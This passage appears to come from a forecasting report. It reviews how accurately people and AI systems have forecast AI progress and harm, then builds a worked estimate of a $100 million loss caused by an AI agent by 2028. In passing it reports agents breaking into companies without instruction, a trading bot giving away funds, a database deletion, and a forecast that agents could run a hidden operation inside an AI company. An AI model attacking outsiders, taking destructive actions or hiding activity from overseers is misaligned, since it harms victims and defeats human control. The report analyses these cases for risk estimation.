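The evidence is better for slightly higher probabilities. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studied 2,005 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It compared 775 events with a fixed date, such as election results, to 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. Most questions about AI incidents have such a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time, but those with a deadline only 17.1%.

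Hoga and Lehmann blame the timing of rewards. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, so a forecaster who expects an early event gets credit early, while a sceptic has to wait until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, and values points earned when it happens 50% more than points earned at the deadline. Under the Brier score, the forecast that maximises the expected reward is

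(0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 27%

Hoga and Lehmann found that when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts tended to be too low, as their theory predicts. But they had only a limited set of such questions, and the pattern could instead come from people overrating dramatic events.

Taken literally, the line fitted to the data lowers a 10% forecast for an event with a deadline to about 5%, and a 5% forecast to less than 1%. Those figures are too precise, since near the ends of the scale the same line also implies forecasts above 100%. The line does suggest that low forecasts for such events are more often too high than too low. But AI questions accounted for only 3% of the predictions about events with a deadline, and half of all forecasts were for less than four months ahead.

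### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were harder. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

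| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

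Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in two technologies, so the mistake was not a general tendency to underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

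Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change forecast, but there was no sign that it beat the trend forecast.

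These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. It also assigns zero probability to a first-of-its-kind incident, so it will score very well every year until one happens.

The organisers found no significant link between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. They had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

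### AI forecasts since then

Later forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of these forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

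In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. But Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

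The 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025 did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
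| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. Most of the forecasters worked or studied in AI, expected it to advance quickly, and were forecasting only a year ahead. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which measures skills much like those agents later used against Hugging Face. Epoch AI attributes this error to some forecasters not extending the existing trend and others thinking companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

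The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people create biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These ratings describe what a model could do, so predicting them is closer to forecasting capability than harm.

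### Resolved questions about AI harm

Far fewer questions about actual harm have resolved. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had the same deadline and covered attacks in which a language model played an important part. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered disruption to critical infrastructure in G20 countries.

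| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Final forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion from an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 | 84 | 0.5% | No |
| Major cyberattack, virus or worm using a language model | End of 2024 | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| AI-enabled state cyberattack on critical infrastructure | End of June 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

These forecasts were easier to get right than their accuracy suggests, because each figure is the last one before the question closed, when the event had almost no time left to happen. The two Metaculus questions ran for more than a year, so forecasts from their opening weeks would be a fairer test.

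RAND's question set a low bar for disruption, which a two-hour outage or a loss of $1 million could have met. But a government, security firm or similar body also had to link the attack to a state, and there had to be credible reports that AI had played a substantial part. These requirements excluded attacks by criminals and accidents in which an agent acted on its own.

Manifold's list of possible AI incidents in 2025 is harder to score because most of its options depend on whether an AI fault caused a particular death, crash or investigation. Three can be judged provisionally from the known agent incidents, though these judgements may differ from how the options resolved.

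| Option | April 2025 | May 2025 | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident caused by a model running in a live system | 45% | 35% | Yes, if the Replit database deletion counts |
| Cybersecurity incident caused by a misaligned agent | 40% | 46% | No |
| Serious incident caused by a misaligned agent | – | 47% | No |

The May prices have a Brier score of 0.285, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for everything. If the Replit deletion didn't count, the score would improve to 0.185. On the two options that had Manifold prices in both April and May, traders moved the prices in the wrong direction between the two months. Three related options in a small market are far too few to show that traders lacked skill.

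### Do forecasters underrate capabilities but not disasters?

Much of this record fits the hypothesis that forecasters underrate gains in AI capability but are about right on whether disasters will happen by a given date. The evidence that they underrate capability gains is fairly good because it comes from several groups over about four years. However, the benchmarks tend to rise together, and the 2025 survey shows that well-informed people can forecast well over a single year.

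There is very little evidence on how accurate forecasts of disasters are. If the three forecasts in the harm table were right, there was a 95% chance that none of the events would happen. If the true probabilities were five times as high, that chance was still 76%. The fact that none happened therefore favours the original forecasts by only about 1.2 to 1. Unauthorised access by an AI, which is less serious than a disaster, happened well before the median date forecast on Metaculus, so forecasts of it may have been too late.

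Some evidence suggests that people expect social harms too early. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario was mostly right about the technology, including the move from chatbots to agents. But Kokotajlo also expected AI systems that changed people's political views and a big surge in AI propaganda, and he now says he was largely wrong about both.

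A plausible explanation is that harm requires more than capability. Someone also has to use the system in a dangerous setting, the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to be large enough to count. A forecaster who underestimates how capable AI will be and overestimates how quickly capability leads to harm could get the chance of a disaster about right. Correcting only the capability forecast would then make the disaster forecast worse. It makes sense to assume that agents' capabilities will progress quickly, but to estimate separately how often agents will have the access needed to cause a large loss.

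Unresolved questions will provide a better test. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. If the risk is constant, that is about a 23% chance each year, so a few more years without such an event would be evidence against the forecast.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary tournament questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters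 on the market questions, although the difference could be due to chance.

*Not So Fast*, from the forecasting company Good Judgment, objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had also warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these objections are sound.

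Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots could not see their forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots averaged −20, which is like giving 49% to something the professionals gave 60%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, which is like giving 59.8% instead of 60%. That difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The best individual humans were still ahead, with professionals taking the top four places.

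On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, because the Cup isn't a strict head-to-head test. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who doubted AI a year earlier, but he now works with a company that makes one of these agents.

### How much AI forecasters rely on existing forecasts

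Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters added to the market prices they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

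The basic models lacked the search tools and other aids that the best systems use, so this experiment probably understates what AI can do alone. The result is still a reason for caution when forecasting a new kind of agent incident, because there may be no market price to start from.

### AI forecasters on questions without precedents

ForecastBench includes few truly new events. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain.

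De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can quickly research base rates for almost every part of a forecast. That should help forecasters find and compare reference classes, but it helps less when there are few records to search or when the past is a poor guide.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. Escalations were rare, and GPT-4o never predicted one, so it missed all five, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the countries' names caught all five but, judging by its scores, also raised about 17 false alarms. Which model is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed war. Newer AI systems forecast much better overall, so this result may not apply to them.

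AI forecasters also still struggle to predict AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one that September. This fits the earlier pattern of underestimating AI capabilities, though one miss doesn't prove poor calibration.

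Alexander also describes a weakness of AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and it is preparing a new test. Companies often need conditional forecasts for agents, for example to compare the chance of a break-in when an agent has internet access with the chance when it doesn't.

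AI forecasters make it faster and cheaper to build a track record. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer many questions quickly. A company could use such a system to forecast hundreds of small events involving its own agents, such as deleted files or blocked attempts to reach the internet, and check the system's calibration within months.

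## A worked forecast of the first $100 million loss caused by an AI agent

This forecast, made in early December 2026, estimates the chance that an AI agent causes at least $100 million in confirmed losses by 31 December 2028. It counts only losses to people or organisations that did not deploy the agent, and it excludes cases where someone told the agent to do harm.

### Has it already happened?

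The forecast would need a higher threshold if such a loss had already occurred. The most obvious candidates are the outages of November 2026, which cost the United States over $6 billion according to an estimate in CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). AI played a part in some of them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff for Senator Mark Warner linked failures at several large banks to botched software patches, which the banks were rushing out to fix weaknesses that AI models had found. But the experts Forlini interviewed describe people approving those patches, and she notes that it is hard to divide the blame between the people and the AI.

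The other November outages have weaker links to agents. Microsoft's email and office services failed from 12 to 14 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load. Officials denied that a halt to US flights was connected to a new AI system for air traffic. That system only makes recommendations to people, according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026).

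Amazon's shopping site also had several outages in March. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page. An internal document had first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that line before a meeting about the incidents.

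The largest known loss that an AI agent caused directly and by mistake is still the cryptocurrency that the trading bot Lobstar Wilde gave away. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values it at $441,000, while the bot's own figure was about $250,000. Criminals have caused larger losses with AI's help, but they intended the harm. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) puts this year's cryptocurrency thefts at over $600 million.

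| Case in 2026 | Estimated loss | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency thefts | Over $600 million | People used AI to steal |
| Microsoft outage | Under $100 million to $700 million in insured losses | No agent is known to have caused it |
| Bank outages | No separate figure | People apparently approved the patches |
| Amazon outages | No public figure | An engineer acted on an agent's advice |
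| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 | Too small, and the bot's owner bore the loss |
| Hugging Face break-in | None reported | No known loss of this size |

The event therefore doesn't seem to have happened yet, and the threshold can stay at $100 million. Smaller accidents are common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record and spent about $50,000 in under an hour.

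### Resolution criteria

These cases show where the rules need to be precise. The question resolves "yes" if all of the following are true:

1. **Agent.** An AI model that can run commands or use tools took the action that caused the loss, and no person approved that action. A person who installs faulty AI-written code, or follows an agent's bad advice, breaks the chain.
2. **Instruction.** Nobody told the agent to harm the victims. An agent that attacks a real company during a test counts, but an agent that an attacker has tricked into stealing does not.
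3. **Loss.** Parties that did not deploy the agent lost at least $100 million in stolen or destroyed property, repairs and interrupted business. Fines and falls in share prices don't count. Losses with a single cause count as one incident, however many agents or victims there are.
4. **Date.** The agent acted by 31 December 2028, and confirmation came by the end of 2029.
5. **Confirmation.** A court, regulator or audited account gives the figure. Failing that, the median of at least three independent estimates must reach $100 million.
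6. **Judges.** Three people named in advance, with no stake in the answer, decide by majority.

The fifth rule could easily decide the outcome. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) lists three estimates of the insured losses. The analytics firm CyberCube thought they would most likely be below $100 million, the ratings agency Morningstar DBRS gave $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure gave $700 million. The median is above $100 million, so the outage would have met the rule on size, but it would have failed if every estimate had to reach that amount.

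### Rates that match the question

The rates from earlier sections are for events somewhat different from the one forecast here, so they need adjusting first. Large worm outbreaks have happened about 0.2 times a year and mostly hurt outsiders, but people wrote those worms on purpose. Halving the rate to 0.1 a year allows for this difference, though the size of the reduction is a guess.

The trading record has the opposite problem. Knight Capital and UBS each lost over $100 million through their own software, so neither case would count. The Flash Crash did hurt other traders, though nobody knows by how much. Counting it as one case in 21 years gives a rate of about 0.05 a year.

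For industry, the best data come from nuclear reactors. Of the four core melts in Rose and Sweeting's count, Chernobyl and Fukushima clearly cost outsiders more than $100 million. The costs of Three Mile Island fell mainly on its owner, and the 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland caused no known loss of that size to outsiders. Two accidents in about 21,000 reactor-years imply a rate of 0.04 accidents a year across 415 running reactors.

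The forecast estimates the probability from the agents' own record in two ways, and splits the class's weight equally between them. The first applies the gamma-Poisson formula, using only the fact that no loss has reached $100 million. It gives a high probability because there has been so little exposure. The second starts from the largest known loss, $441,000, and assumes that losses ten times as large are about a fifth as common, as among nuclear incidents. We would then expect about 0.022 losses of at least $100 million for each loss of at least $441,000. This method gives a low probability because it assumes that no other loss of at least $441,000 went unreported.

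All of these rates also need a measure of exposure. Suppose that agent use in 2026 counts as half a year of exposure to a widely used technology, and that use that could cause a very large loss doubles each year. Then 2025 and 2026 together count as 0.75 years, 2027 counts as one and 2028 as two, so the forecast for 2027 and 2028 covers three years of exposure. Total use may grow faster, but much of the growth will be in tasks that could never cause a $100 million loss.

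| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worm outbreaks | 0.2 a year | Measured, with weak loss estimates |
| Share of the worm rate that applies | Half | Judgement |
| Trading failures that hurt outsiders | 1 in 21 years | Measured, but including the Flash Crash is a judgement |
| Core melts that hurt outsiders | 2 in 21,000 reactor-years | Measured |
| Agent losses of $100 million | None | Measured, from patchy records |
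| Largest known agent loss | $441,000 | Measured |
| Tail exponent | 0.7 | Measured for nuclear incidents; using it for agents is a judgement |
| Agent use in 2026 | Half a year of a mature technology | Judgement |
| Growth in relevant use | Doubles yearly | Judgement |
| Shape of the prior (*a*) | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Weights | Equal for the four classes | Judgement |

### The arithmetic

For a known rate, the expected number of losses is three times the rate, and the usual formula gives the probability of at least one loss. The last column shows each probability multiplied by its weight.

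| Class | Rate | Expected losses | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worms | 0.1 | 0.30 | 26% | 25% | 6.5 points |
| Trading | 0.05 | 0.15 | 14% | 25% | 3.5 points |
| Reactors | 0.04 | 0.12 | 11% | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Agents, from the count of zero | Unknown | 1 − (0.75/3.75)^0.5 | 55% | 12.5% | 6.9 points |
| Agents, from the largest loss | 0.03 | 0.09 | 9% | 12.5% | 1.1 points |
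| Total | | | | 100% | 21% |

Averaging the log-odds of the four classes instead would give 19%, so the pooling method makes little difference here, and three other inputs matter much more.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in relevant use | 1.5 times | 14% | 3 times | 34% |
| What 2026 was worth | A quarter of a year | 15% | A full year | 31% |
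| Reading of the agents' own record | Largest loss only | 15% | Count of zero only | 27% |
| All three together | | 6% | | 55% |

The two inputs that affect this forecast most are both judgements, so better data on agent use would improve it more than another decade of worm records would.

### Adjusting for July and for new safeguards

The reference classes don't account for the break-ins of 2026, which showed that agents can decide to attack a company without being told to, and can do so in large groups. If we think such incidents are twice as likely if a $100 million loss is coming than if it isn't, they double the odds of that loss. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) points out that the incidents caused no reported damage, so a larger increase is hard to justify.

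New safeguards are a reason to lower the odds. In Anthropic's recreated break-in, the share of runs with severe harm fell from about 80% to 30% in newer models. That is one company's result on one scenario, and many businesses run agents without comparable monitoring. This evidence might justify reducing the odds by a quarter.

A further reduction of 15% allows for losses that an agent caused but that nobody can attribute to it. The disputes over the bank and Amazon outages suggest that this will happen fairly often.

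Together these changes multiply the odds by 2 × 0.75 × 0.85, or about 1.3. **That raises the forecast from 21% to 25%**, and the range from 6%–55% to 7%–61%. All three multipliers are judgements, and the evidence can't support changing the odds by more than about a factor of two in either direction. Changes within that limit would give forecasts from 12% to 34%.

### Comparison with other forecasts

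In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

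Multiplying the figures gives a probability of about 16% by 2031 for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. If the risk is constant over time, these become roughly 7% and 8% by the end of 2028. Both are much lower than the 25% forecast, but the panel's event is also much larger. If each death counts as $10 million, as in one of Manifold's questions, 50 deaths equal a $500 million loss. With a tail exponent of 0.7, the 25% forecast implies about a 9% chance of a loss that large.

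The close match is partly luck, because the two questions differ in scope and the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's question includes military systems and people who use AI as a weapon, which the $100 million question excludes. Panel members most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and an agent acting alone could cause either.

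Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which is harder to reconcile with this forecast. Their estimate converts to about 40% over two years, while the 25% forecast implies only about a 6% chance of a $1 billion loss. The Metaculus question includes AI systems other than agents, but that probably can't explain a sevenfold gap. The forecasters evidently expected large failures to be more common than these reference classes suggest, which is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously.

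Manifold's market *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April. It covers three outcomes for the company that deployed the agent: damage of over $1 billion, bankruptcy, or the loss of half its market value. Companies are more exposed to their own agents than outsiders are, so a higher probability makes sense despite the higher threshold. But few people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of what a larger group would think.

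Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* concerns a different kind of event. It gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm that the agents in the July break-in stole OpenAI's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. That question is mainly about what investigators will find out about a past event. A theft would also hurt OpenAI, which deployed the agents, so it would not count here unless outsiders lost money too.

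Cotra forecast that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents would be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. She could be right without anyone losing $100 million by 2028, since a hidden operation would avoid causing noticeable damage. Her forecast is a reason to expect more severe incidents, but it doesn't give a rate of financial loss.

### What insurers' decisions imply

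Insurers have strong incentives to estimate these losses well, but so far many are excluding them instead of publishing a price. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the standard clauses. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) reports that the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally said in November that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it.

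An exclusion is weak evidence that insurers think a $100 million agent loss is likely. Most AI lawsuits so far concern issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and the standard exclusions apply to those risks as well as to accidents by agents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that insurers also exclude AI because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and because they have little past data for setting a price.

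For insurers, the largest possible loss matters more than the average loss, as a rough calculation shows. A 25% chance over two years means about 0.29 expected losses above $100 million in that period. If those losses follow a tail exponent of 0.7 and cannot exceed $10 billion, they average $720 million, and the expected cost is about $100 million a year. That is 0.7% of the global cyber insurance market, which Munich Re valued at nearly $15 billion last year. If the maximum loss is $1 trillion instead, the expected cost is about $500 million a year, or 3.4% of the market. The market could absorb either expected cost, but a single loss near the maximum could ruin it. An insurer might therefore exclude losses caused by agents from its coverage even if it thought 25% was far too high.

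Rooprai and Saini report that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL do insure specific failures, such as false output from a model. Ordinary cyber policies are broader, but insurers are still working out whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Exclusions could also make it harder to confirm a loss, because victims without cover don't file claims. Lawsuits over denied claims might provide some of the missing figures.

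### What should change the forecast

The first four new forecasts in the table come from rerunning the calculation with the same final adjustment. The next two come from doubling or halving the odds, which is a judgement.

| Observation | New forecast |
|---|---|
| No such loss by the end of 2027 | 16% |
| An agent causes a confirmed $10 million loss to outsiders in the next few months | 32% |
| Good data show relevant use tripling each year | 40% |
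| Good data show relevant use growing by only half each year | 18% |
| A group of agents seriously damages an outside company during ordinary work | 40% |
| Most large companies set firm limits on what agents can spend, delete or change without approval | 14% |
| Investigators find that an agent has already caused a loss that meets the criteria | 100%, and a new question starts at $1 billion |

A forecaster shouldn't add up several changes to the forecast that have the same cause. If a group of agents causes a $10 million loss, the second and fifth rows describe the same incident, so the forecast should rise only to about 40%. Announcements of new safeguards should change the forecast little until tests or incident records show that the safeguards work, because Knight Capital's failure came a year after a rule meant to prevent such losses took effect.

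A quiet 2027 lowers the forecast by only nine points because two-thirds of the expected exposure falls in 2028.
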